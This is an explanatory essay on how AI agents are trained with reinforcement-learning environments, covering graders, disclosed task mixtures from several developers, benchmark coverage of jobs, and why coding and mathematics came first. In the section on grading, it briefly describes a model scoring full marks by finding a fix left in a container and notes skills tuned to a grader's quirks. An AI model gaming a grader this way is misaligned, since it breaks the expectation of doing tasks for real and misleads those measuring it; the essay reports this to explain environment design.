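# How training data and environments shape which abilities AI agents improve

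## How agents are trained and what counts as their training distribution

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can run code, open files, search documents or click buttons, and the result of each action becomes part of its input for the next step. Agents have improved faster at some kinds of work than others, especially programming, and a common explanation is that developers train them mostly on that work. Whether this explanation holds depends on what agents practise, how practice changes a model, and how far skill at one kind of work carries over to another.

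Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is much better at some tasks than others. It solves 88.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own documents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, the same model completed 20.6% of 108 longer computer tasks from everyday and professional life. One task is an expense claim, for which the agent has to read the reimbursement rules, find the right amounts among messy receipts, match them to bank charges, fill in a form on an old web portal and ask the user about an inconsistency. The model scores 83.5% on an earlier desktop benchmark with much shorter tasks, so clicking and typing are not the main obstacle.

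Length accounts for part of the gap, since the median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. But of the tasks that a skilled person finishes in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. XLANG Lab counted a task as easy if five models earned more than 0.7 of the available credit on average, and hard if they averaged below 0.3. The group chose these cut-offs for illustration, and other cut-offs would change the percentages.

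*Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 200 practical Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from a Chinese national computing exam. The agents earned 53.0% and 68.8% of the points, compared with 95.5% for solutions that exam candidates had shared online. Nearly all of the agents' programs ran without error, but the agents lost points on details such as the exact name of a style, a colour value or the layout of a chart.

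Newer models do better, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on *OSWorld 2.0*, but Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, notes that this score includes partial credit and covers only a subset of the tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit on the full set. Counting only finished tasks, Steel.dev lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, from a run in which Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading. Models may no longer be weak at some office work. *EfficientSkill* (2026) reports 88.6% accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 on spreadsheet tasks when the model had a page or two of learned instructions and some helper code. On a broader set of 100 everyday errands, the best of the twelve models compared in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) passed 62.5% of attempts.

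A model's capability profile is how well it performs on each kind of task. Two models of similar overall strength can have quite different profiles. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9 on tasks that need visual precision. On tasks where the agent had to stop and ask the user something, GPT-5.5 scored 43.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 52.0, although there were only six such tasks.

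### What each stage of training consumes

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots that answer one question, which in effect make a single decision. An agent makes a sequence of decisions in an environment that it sees only in part and that changes as it acts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's behaviour as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability that it takes action aₜ at step t given the history hₜ of everything it has observed, done and received as reward so far. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, determine π. Because every stage of training adjusts the same weights, practice at one kind of task can change performance at another.

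In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a fixed corpus of text, much of it from the web. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on a mixture that developers weight toward chosen material, such as code. Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. For an agent, the response is a full record of actions and results, which a stronger "teacher" model often produces. Zhang and colleagues note that good examples are hard to obtain in sufficient numbers.

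In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks without needing worked examples. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. When an automatic check decides whether an attempt is correct, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Li and colleagues stress that developers can keep changing the tasks to suit what the model can currently do, whereas the difficulty of a fixed dataset stays the same as the model improves.

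AI developers reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as training examples in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts for the research institute Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that sell them training tasks. Fine-tuning needs only a single good attempt, so it suits tasks where nobody can reliably score attempts or where the attempts all turn out much the same. One founder said that developers behind the frontier lean toward fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

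### One task from start to finish

During reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which consists of the actions it can take and the files, software or simulated applications those actions affect. A task is an instruction to reach a goal in an environment, together with a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores an attempt. An attempt is one complete try at a task, which papers call a rollout or a trajectory. Some developers use "environment" to mean a single task with its files.

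One example of a training task is repairing a code repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. A developer picks a point in that history when some of the project's tests fail, then packs the files and necessary tools into a container, an isolated working copy that the model can change without affecting anything else. The model receives an instruction to fix the bug. It searches the files, reads the error message, edits some code, runs the tests, perhaps edits again, and stops. The grader then runs tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The second group checks that the repair didn't break something else. The attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

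The model attempts the same task many times, each time from a fresh copy. If two of eight attempts succeed, the pass rate is 25%. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each attempt's score with the group's average. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below it. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

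If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Tasks are therefore useful only within a limited range of difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At around 70%, a developer might retire the task and move on to harder ones. A task with a 0% pass rate may become useful later, after the model has improved on others. So a list of tasks is only a rough guide to what a model is learning from in a given week of training.

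The grader also has to be sound. A model can find the repair in later versions of the project that someone forgot to remove from the container, and a grader that only runs tests will give this full marks. Training then reinforces looking up answers. The people Barber and Denain spoke to said resistance to such tricks was the most important quality of an environment.

In an office task, the environment might be a clone of Excel, and the instruction might be to turn a long list of sales into a pivot table, a summary that groups the rows and adds them up, showing revenue by region. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. The cycle of attempts, scores and updates is the same as for the repository, but the number of tasks per environment differs. One spreadsheet clone can support hundreds of tasks because it can open any number of workbooks. Coding environments more often hold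 one task each, because preparing another repository is relatively easy.

Grading is also less clean. In the exam that Lv and colleagues used, a typical task has 20 to 70 separate criteria, each checking a property of the saved document. The right font on one phrase, for example, earns 0.8 points out of 100. Some checks need a working copy of Microsoft Office. In one Excel task, the agent got every formula right but lost 13 points on a chart's settings. The instructions in *EfficientSkill* include a rule to write computed values into the spreadsheet and never formulas, because the grader would read a formula as an empty cell, though many employers would prefer the formula. An agent's score on office tasks can therefore reflect its knowledge of the grader as well as its skill with spreadsheets.

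Some office work has no single reference solution, so developers use a second model to judge it. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) packages code and office tasks in the same format, but scores the code with hidden tests and the office work with a blend of fixed rules and a model's judgement. It warns that the two sets of scores are not comparable. One *ShellBench* task shows how much the grader can affect scores. The agent had to choose a restaurant for a dinner party from conflicting records, and it chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts. Only 152 attempts passed, because the grader also required the answer to name the files behind the decision, and 331 attempts failed on that alone. Differences in grading may also explain part of the gap between 88.6% for software repair and 20.6% for long computer tasks. Much of the gap is probably real, but its size can't be determined from the two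 percentages alone.

### Four measures of concentration

The training mixture, which researchers also call the training distribution, is the kinds of data and tasks a model is trained on and the share of training each receives. Calling a mixture "concentrated on coding" is ambiguous because concentration can be measured in at least four ways: by tasks, environments, attempts, or the computing power that the attempts and updates use. In the invented example below, a developer has 2,000 code repositories with one task each and 20 office applications with 300 tasks each. The model makes 32 attempts at each coding task and 8 at each office task, and an office attempt uses twice as much computing power as a coding attempt.

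| What one counts | Coding | Office work | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 2,000 | 20 | 99% |
| Tasks | 2,000 | 6,000 | 25% |
| Attempts | 64,000 | 48,000 | 57% |
| Computing power (units) | 256,000 | 384,000 | 40% |

In this example, coding leads by number of environments and attempts, while office work leads by number of tasks and computing power. Such a split is plausible because attempts per task and computing power per attempt both vary. Developers retire some tasks early and persist with others, and the computing power an attempt uses depends on its length. Length can differ widely even on identical tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens (word fragments) per task and GPT-5.5 about 37,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the startup Mechanize that the computing for reinforcement learning costs roughly $2,400 per task, but a single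 figure can't be used to divide the total between domains.

Which measure matters depends on how one thinks agents learn. If they generalize by meeting many different settings, 20 office applications may offer little variety, however many tasks they contain. If repetition matters more, the number of attempts is a better measure. Computing power comes closest to what a developer pays for, but it includes attempts at tasks where every attempt scored the same, and those taught the model nothing. When applied only to reinforcement learning, all four measures miss the text the model saw in pretraining and the successful attempts that developers reused in earlier stages. Outsiders can rarely count any of this. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers divided their use of his company's environments between reinforcement learning and producing worked examples, he thought the question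 would be hard to answer.

### A weak and a strong claim

Training might explain what agents are good at in a weak or a strong sense. The weak claim is that training on a kind of task improves agents most at that kind of task. The strong claim is that the training mixture explains most of the variation in agents' performance between domains. The strong claim could be false even if the weak one is true, for instance if office tasks would remain harder for agents after any amount of practice.

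Testing the weak form requires a controlled experiment. Researchers would train one copy of a model on coding and an identical copy on office work, with the same budget, then test both copies on both kinds of task. The fair comparison is between the two copies on the same test. Comparing the coding copy's gain in coding with its gain in office work would mean comparing scores from different graders, which has the problem described above. The experiment also measures transfer, the change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another, which can be negative.

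*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that a model became better at software engineering after training on a collection with no software tasks. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that the model had learned general habits for long tasks, such as keeping to a goal and verifying results. This positive transfer does not refute the weak form, because an equal amount of training on software might have helped more. It is harder to reconcile with the strong form, because the more widely practice carries over, the less it should matter how developers divide training between domains.

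The strong form needs more evidence, and that evidence is harder to get. Suppose that an agent passes 80% of coding tasks and 40% of office tasks under equally strict grading, and that a developer retrains it with equal shares of both. If the gap shrinks from 40 points to 15, the mixture accounted for 25 of the 40 points and the strong form holds for that pair of domains, but if the gap shrinks only to 30, the strong form fails. The result might also depend on which of the four measures the developer chose to equalize.

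Without such an experiment, one can only compare existing models and domains, where the causes are hard to separate. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers favour work that is both valuable and easy to quantify. A domain that gets a lot of training is therefore likely to have clean graders too, and a high score in it could come from either. Some failures may also have little to do with the training mixture. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up window drifts across the screen of a booking site. The agent works from a screenshot, so the window has moved by the time it clicks the close button. A person can close the window easily, but it is not obvious that a larger share of office tasks in training would help an agent that sees only still images.

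## Which kinds of tasks agents are trained and tested on

Both claims are about what share of training goes to each kind of task, and the leading closed laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not publish those shares. Outsiders have to infer them from reports by developers that release their models' weights, from people who build and sell training tasks, and from the benchmarks that developers use to test agents.

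### Disclosed task counts

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model of the same name, lists about 85,000 agent tasks. In code-agent tasks, the model repairs faults in real software repositories. In search-agent tasks, it answers obscure questions by searching the web. Code-interpreter tasks are problems in mathematics, logic and data science that the model solves by running code in a notebook, so they are closer to reasoning exercises than to software engineering. General-agent tasks include planning a three-day trip under rules about hotels, restaurants and spending.

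The electronics company Xiaomi used similar categories a month later in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), but with more tasks. Many of its code tasks come from faults that users reported in projects on GitHub, the main host of open-source software. About 30,000 tasks are command-line problems that Xiaomi adapted from questions on programming forums.

Three other reports describe the mixture in different units. NVIDIA lists kinds of environment in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). IQuest Research, which builds agents that work through a command line, gives figures for the earlier stages of training in *IQuest-Q1* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains how DeepSeek now generates its tasks. Percentages in the table are shares of each report's total.

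| Report | Stage of training | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Reinforcement learning | 24,667 code-agent tasks (29%), 50,275 search-agent (59%), 5,908 code-interpreter (7%), 4,417 general-agent (5%) |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Reinforcement learning | 120,000 code tasks (37.5%), 150,000 search (47%), 50,000 general (16%) |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Reinforcement learning | 21 environments covering mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, instruction following, long inputs, puzzles and agent tasks |
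| *IQuest-Q1* | Pretraining and mid-training | Code rises from 40% to 70% of the data in the second stage of pretraining; over a million executable instances built from code repositories for mid-training |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Reinforcement learning | Two automated pipelines for making tasks, one for coding agents and one for general agents |

Search tasks outnumber code tasks in agent training by about two to one at DeepSeek and five to four at Xiaomi. Search tasks are probably easier to produce in large numbers. DeepSeek's software picks an obscure subject from the web, explores it with a search tool, and writes a question and answer, which other agents check. Every question can use the same search tool, but a code task usually needs its own container, and Xiaomi's automated set-up succeeded only 70% of the time.

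Task counts do not show how much computing power each kind of task received, and ranking them by computing power could well give a different order. Xiaomi trained specialist teacher models, then used them to guide the training of the model it released. Its best teacher for software repair came from reinforcement learning, but its best teacher on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, came from supervised fine-tuning. The 150,000 search tasks may therefore have used less reinforcement learning than the 120,000 code tasks. But search attempts can be very long. When DeepSeek tested its model on search, at least a fifth of the cases exceeded the 128,000 tokens the model can take in at once. DeepSeek puts its whole post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, but that figure does not show how the budget was split between domains.

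The two sets of counts also leave out training that doesn't involve agents. DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models in mathematics, programming and logical reasoning, alongside specialists in coding, search and general agent work. It then trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together in a single stage. NVIDIA also now trains on all its tasks at once, whereas it trained its earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family.

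NVIDIA's 21 environments are hard to compare with the 1,827 that DeepSeek counts for its general tasks alone, because NVIDIA appears to use "environment" to mean a whole family of tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building agents, reports that Nemotron 3 Super's training involved 1.2 million attempts, but this figure is second-hand and combines all the domains.

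Published task counts depend partly on what the model could already do. NVIDIA removes prompts that the model consistently answers correctly before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts, and kept a search question only if every answer from a varied group of agents was wrong. A domain can therefore end up with few tasks because the model found most of the candidates too easy or impossible.

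*IQuest-Q1* suggests that training leaned more toward code, as expected for a command-line agent. IQuest Research first trained four expert models for the final model to learn from. One specialized in terminal work, web development and coding workflows, another in operating several commercial coding tools, and a third in long coding and cybersecurity tasks. The fourth covered professional work, web search, conversation and reasoning. However, IQuest Research spread the general tasks over a wide range of jobs, using the US government's Standard Occupational Classification. A developer can therefore cover one category of tasks broadly while still weighting the model's training heavily toward another.

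DeepSeek's mix of tasks now depends partly on who uses the model. Volunteers among its employees and outside partners send back records of their work with it. For general agents, DeepSeek builds imitations of the business software that appears in these records and recreates situations in which the model failed. For coding agents, it selects sessions that were highly complex or went badly, and adds tasks from popular GitHub projects. Work that these early users rarely attempt will be scarce in such data, however economically important it is.

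DeepSeek used standard training methods after pretraining, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to improvements in the scale, diversity and verifiability of its tasks and environments. If that is right, what a model trains on currently matters much more than the choice of algorithm. But DeepSeek also changed the model's architecture and pretraining data in the same release, so the contribution of the tasks is hard to isolate. The claim is also about overall gains, so it does not settle whether the mixture of tasks explains differences between domains.

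### What developers buy

Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026 provide more information about closed laboratories, because the 18 interviewees included people at frontier laboratories. Nine spoke with Barber and Denain, nine answered in writing, and four more people checked the account. The sample was small and not random, and the article appeared in a newsletter meant for informal and opinionated pieces. Several interviewees also sell environments for a living, which gives them a reason to describe demand as strong. The answers are useful for judging which way the market is moving, but much less useful for judging the relative size of its parts.

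Mathematics and coding tasks came first and are still the most common, according to a researcher at one of the newer AI companies. One interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. Coding tasks are still in high demand, and a founder described a move from isolated repairs toward work in a software engineer's full set-up, with a code host, an issue tracker and an editor. These tasks involve some of the coordination found in office work, so a count of "coding" tasks may cover a broader set of skills than it did a few years ago.

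Enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, making slides from a brief or updating customer records, were a major area of growth. Some require the agent to work from screenshots, while others let it call the software directly. One founder expected these tasks to "explode this year", but a laboratory researcher complained that many suppliers quickly generate buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Models may therefore get less practice from enterprise environments than the spending on them suggests. Interviewees also reported growing interest in longer tasks and in tasks where the agent interacts with a user over several turns.

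The suppliers include specialized startups and older data companies, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, that used to sell mainly human-labelled examples. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures in dollars per quarter. Some are exclusive, while others let the supplier sell the same tasks to several laboratories, which would make those laboratories' mixtures of training tasks more alike. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion in 2026. Neither figure includes a breakdown by domain.

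Developers also use environments they do not buy. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing", meaning that laboratories were building more environments themselves. They do this partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret. In some domains, such as AI research, their own staff are the experts. Laboratories could therefore be buying the fewest environments for the work they consider most important. Some software companies also have partnerships with laboratories, including Benchling with Anthropic for biology, and Shopify and Stripe with OpenAI for shopping. Barber and Denain think these companies probably help make environments, but do not know the details.

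Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year. Later work is consistent with the growth in office tasks that their interviewees described. DeepSeek imitates a range of business software for its general agents, from common commercial applications to specialized internal systems. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), researchers trained five versions of an NVIDIA model on tasks built by experts. Only one was for software engineering, and the others were for following constraints, using tools, reading charts and handling documents. The experiment gives an idea of the range of tasks now available, but little evidence of how much of each kind a laboratory would buy for a general model.

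### What benchmarks cover

Benchmarks are much easier to study than private training data because researchers usually publish them. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They included benchmarks in which the agent acts in an interactive environment and at least some tasks correspond to real work.

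Wang and colleagues made two maps of human work from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each of 1,016 occupations. The first groups the occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. The second divides work into 41 activities that occur across occupations, such as getting information or working with computers. They added official figures on employment and pay. They also had a language model label each task in the database as digital or physical to estimate how much of each job family's work takes place on a computer.

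They then gave GPT-5 each benchmark task's instructions and the categories, and asked it to choose all the categories that applied, so a single task can count toward several job families. To save money, they analysed a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing small batches from each benchmark until new tasks added little to the range of categories. GPT-5 assigned a usable job family to 91.2% of the tasks and a usable activity to 95.5%.

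People then checked some of GPT-5's choices. The paper's main text describes a check of 90 randomly chosen tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on job families and 89.3% on activities. An appendix instead describes a sample of 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The two accounts do not match, but in both, roughly one label in ten was doubtful. The reviewers saw GPT-5's labels first, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had chosen the labels themselves. Some tasks are also ambiguous. For example, building a music recommendation system could be media work because of its subject or computer work because it requires programming.

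The benchmarks turned out to be overwhelmingly about computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Several job families with a lot of digital work receive little attention:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

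These last percentages are shares of 19,179 examples, which is more than the sample contains, probably because many tasks count toward more than one job family. Management has about 270 of these examples and legal work has fewer than 60. With so few, labelling errors matter. If GPT-5 had missed a legal element in 0.3% of the other examples, the true share for legal work would be twice as high. That share would still be tiny, so the conclusion that benchmarks neglect legal work is more reliable than the exact percentage.

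The pattern for activities is similar. Benchmark tasks cluster around getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each activity by its importance to each job. Interacting with other people is part of most jobs but rare in the benchmarks. Together, the 43 benchmarks include tasks from 85.4% of the activities and 56.5% of the job families. A benchmark with fewer tasks can span more job families. OpenAI's GDPval has 220 professional tasks from 47.8% of the job families, while SWE-bench has 2,294 software tasks from 13.0%.

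Even this coverage may be overstated, because a benchmark task can belong to a job family without much resembling the job. Wang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks simplify the work they represent and leave out its context. More than a quarter of the tasks require a single activity, and only 8.5% span more than three job families.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to researchers favouring work for which they can easily write instructions and check results. They acknowledge that coding ability can be useful in other jobs, since software can do many kinds of work. For example, an agent can do some accounting by writing a program to reconcile invoices. The comparison with employment therefore shows which jobs the benchmarks represent directly, and agents may be more useful in the other jobs than those jobs' small shares of the benchmarks suggest.

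### Whether benchmarks can stand in for training data

Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks as a main influence on the tasks developers use in training, but their study measures only the benchmarks. If the influence is strong enough, counting benchmark tasks would give a rough estimate of the training mixtures that laboratories keep private. Comparing those counts with the disclosed mixtures is one way to check.

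Agents' training tasks resemble the benchmarks in kind. DeepSeek groups its agent test results under code, search and tool use, which nearly match the headings for its training tasks. Its code tasks follow the same format as SWE-bench. Some environments come directly from benchmarks. Prime Intellect offers to pay people who build environments, and Barber and Denain note that several of these environments are based on prominent benchmarks. The two activities that dominate in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, getting information and working with computers, also look a lot like the search and code tasks that dominate the disclosed counts.

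Search is the largest category of agent tasks at both DeepSeek and Xiaomi, but this is hard to see in the benchmark study, whose 43 benchmarks do not include BrowseComp, which DeepSeek, Xiaomi and IQuest Research all use to test search. A classification by occupation would also spread search tasks across many job families, because search questions can be about any subject.

The sampling adds to the problem. Three benchmarks, covering collaborative programming, business software and online shopping, supply about two-thirds of the 72,342 tasks. Wang and colleagues reduced this imbalance by taking around 300 tasks each from most of the larger benchmarks. SWE-bench and the shopping benchmark WebShop therefore contribute 300 tasks each, although developers do not give them equal attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *IQuest-Q1* both report scores on versions of SWE-bench, and neither reports any on WebShop.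 Weighting each benchmark by how often developers use it to compare models would give a better estimate of what they aim for.

It would also have to keep up with changes in the field. IQuest Research reports 13 results under coding and 17 under general capabilities. The general ones include JobBench, APEX-Agents and AutomationBench, which test agents on workplace tasks and were not covered by Wang and colleagues. Interviewees described a surge in enterprise tasks during roughly the same period in which the benchmark study found little outside programming. Training may have broadened before the benchmarks did, or the new tasks may still have been a small part of the total. It is hard to tell without figures from the laboratories.

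A benchmark also doesn't show how much a model has practised the skills it tests. DeepSeek says its model did not encounter the environments and tools of its tool-use benchmarks during reinforcement learning. The model scored 80.3% on one of them, a test of customer service, and between 35% and 46% on the other three. A developer may rely on training in other environments to improve a model's performance on a benchmark.

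Benchmarks are therefore reasonable evidence that developers train agents on a certain kind of task, but poor evidence of how much. They are especially weak evidence for the domains at the bottom of the list. For example, they contain too few legal tasks to establish how much legal training agents get or how well they do legal work.

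## Why coding and mathematics came first

OpenAI began the current wave of reinforcement learning with o1, which it trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, as Barber and Denain recount. Mathematics needed the least preparation. A competition problem comes with an answer, and a model can usually solve it without tools, so the developer doesn't need to build an environment. Grading mostly means comparing the model's answer with the known one, though this takes some care. Xiaomi uses both ordinary programs and a language model to check attempts against stored solutions, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. Code does need an environment, but programmers had already produced most of the parts in their normal work.

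### From a GitHub issue to a training task

When users find a fault in a program on GitHub, they describe it in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. Careful programmers also add tests that show the fault is gone. An AI developer can use the issue as the instruction, the accepted change as the reference solution (the "gold patch") and the tests as the grader.

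DeepSeek mined millions of these pairs of issues and pull requests, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. It used simple rules and a language model's judgement to keep pairs with a reasonable description of the fault, a matching fix and tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes similar filters for SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks. SWE-rebench includes a change only if the maintainers merged it into the main version of the project and it affects more than one file.

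The developer then has to get the software running as it was just before the fix, with the libraries it depended on at the time. DeepSeek gives this job to an agent, running on a DeepSeek model, that installs packages, resolves conflicts between them and runs the tests. For SWE-rebench, a language model reads the project's installation notes and configuration files and writes the commands for setting it up. Xiaomi's automated set-up covers eight programming languages.

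Next, the developer runs the tests without the gold patch and then with it. DeepSeek keeps the task only if at least one test changes from failing to passing and none changes from passing to failing. DeepSeek later uses the same tests to grade the model's attempts. It also converts the results to a standard format, so the same grading software works across languages such as Python, Java and C++.

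The developer then packages the working copy as a container. Xiaomi's cluster ran more than 10,000 containers at once. Finally, the developer filters the tasks by difficulty. Xiaomi used pass rates to remove command-line tasks that were too simple or whose grading looked unreliable.

Most candidates don't make it through this filtering. SWE-rebench began with about 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, just under 5%. The rejected candidates mainly wasted computing time, since no expert had to write them. Developers can also plant new faults in a project that already runs. Kourabi and Patel describe a method, SWE-smith, that has a language model insert errors into working functions, or uses a program to remove loops and swap the branches of a conditional. It keeps a planted fault if at least one existing test then fails.

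### The same steps for a contract

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to review a supplier's contract and propose changes for a client. No public archive contains the first draft of each contract along with the lawyer's advice, the signed version and what happened afterwards. Law firms and their clients hold these records and usually must keep them confidential.

Even with the records, the setting would be hard to rebuild. A good lawyer would want to know what the client had agreed with other suppliers, how much risk it could bear and how badly it needed the deal. Some of this may be in emails, and some only in people's heads. The instruction would also be ambiguous, since two competent lawyers could respond to a normal request like "Protect us, but don't lose the supplier" with quite different changes.

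Contract work and management have no real equivalent of the before-and-after check. A program can confirm that a contract limits liability, but not that the limit was worth what the client gave up for it. That might become clear only in a dispute years later, or never. Management decisions are even harder to check, because a company that reorganizes its sales team can't rerun the same period without the reorganization.

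Developers therefore pay people to invent such tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that developers hire lawyers, doctors and finance professionals through contracting firms to design tasks, write model solutions and specify how to score attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried that contractors might have a language model do the work.

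Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to measure how suitable different kinds of work are for reinforcement learning. They had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from the O\*NET database of occupations. Tasks that require a body score zero. The rest receive a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight properties:

- how objectively someone can check the result
- how cheaply a developer can simulate the setting
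- how much of the relevant information the agent can see
- how little the task varies from one case to the next
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how soon and how precisely feedback arrives
- whether software can do the work through commands, without clicking on a screen
- whether the work leaves a product that someone can inspect

A task's score is the average of the eight, rescaled to 0–100. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance. Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average of any group, at 56.1. Chief executives rank low because success in their work is subjective and the setting is hard to simulate. The same task can also score differently in different jobs. Drafting letters is fairly routine for a legal secretary, but a chief executive's letters may involve strategy and high stakes.

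However, office and administrative occupations average 53.2, only three points below computing. Payroll clerks score 75.2 and data entry keyers 76.1, well above the computing average. If these ratings are roughly right, the eight properties cannot explain why training began with programming and reached payroll later. The ratings are predictions by language models, and nobody has compared them with the results of training. Two other language models produced almost the same ranking of occupations, but their ratings may rest on the same assumptions.

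### Separating the causes

The index leaves out whether solved examples exist, who wants the work done and what AI developers know how to do. The biggest difference between programming and payroll is probably that programming has public archives. A program can check the results of both, but companies don't publish their payroll records. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups just for their private code repositories. If so, real project histories are still valuable after developers have used the public ones.

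Programming also suits a model that reads and writes text. Xiaomi's coding agent has only three tools, which run a command, replace text in a file and finish the task, and they work in every repository. An agent that uses office software may need a copy of each application and may have to work from screenshots.

AI developers already employ many programmers who can recognize a bad coding task or a fix that cheats, so they don't need to hire anyone to do this. This advantage is plausible but hard to measure. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Slides and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. It has no need to buy copies of those products, yet Kourabi and Patel describe its purchases of environments as centred on coding and computer use. They attribute its delay in training on its own products to "time and politics". So even a company with the right software and plenty of examples may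 not train on them early.

Customer demand is another possible cause, since programming is a large market and training on code has already produced better products. Demand is less likely to explain why mathematics came first alongside coding, because few businesses need someone to solve competition problems. But mathematics has plenty of solved problems, and its answers are easy to check. Its share may now be shrinking, while coding tasks remain in demand. Developers may therefore have started with what was easy to train and continued with what customers wanted. This is a lot to infer from a few interviews, but the growth in enterprise tasks is consistent with it, since customers want those tasks even though they are harder to build.

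AI developers also use coding agents themselves. DeepSeek's agent, for example, installs old software to help produce the next set of coding tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, AI companies hope their models will help invent their successors, and OpenAI aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. A developer with that goal has a reason to favour coding even if customers would pay as much for something else. Better coding agents should also make training environments for office work cheaper to build, which may eventually lead developers to concentrate less on coding.

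### Wei's argument about verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) attributes the early progress in coding and mathematics mostly to how easy the results are to check. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

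Wei considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is and if each solution can be checked in seconds, with many checked at once. The check must also closely track the quality of solutions and be able to rank better ones above worse ones. Under these conditions, a model can make many updates and learn a lot from each. Software repairs can be checked quickly and in large numbers. They are harder to rank, because an attempt either passes or fails, but Wei notes that averaging over many problems gives a graded measure.

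People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing a way to check answers in advance. An answer key does this for a mathematics problem, and good tests do it for a program. For some questions, this work takes years. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would require a long study.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that verifiability is the best predictor of what AI will learn to do well. He describes it as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something, which requires an environment that allows a fresh start, many attempts and a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025). A code repository meets all three conditions, but a negotiation with a real supplier does not, because the AI cannot start it over.

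Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. But as Wei observes, researchers rarely adopt a benchmark they can't score. Few popular benchmarks therefore test hard-to-verify work, and without that comparison, AI's record on the easy-to-verify ones can't show how much verifiability mattered.

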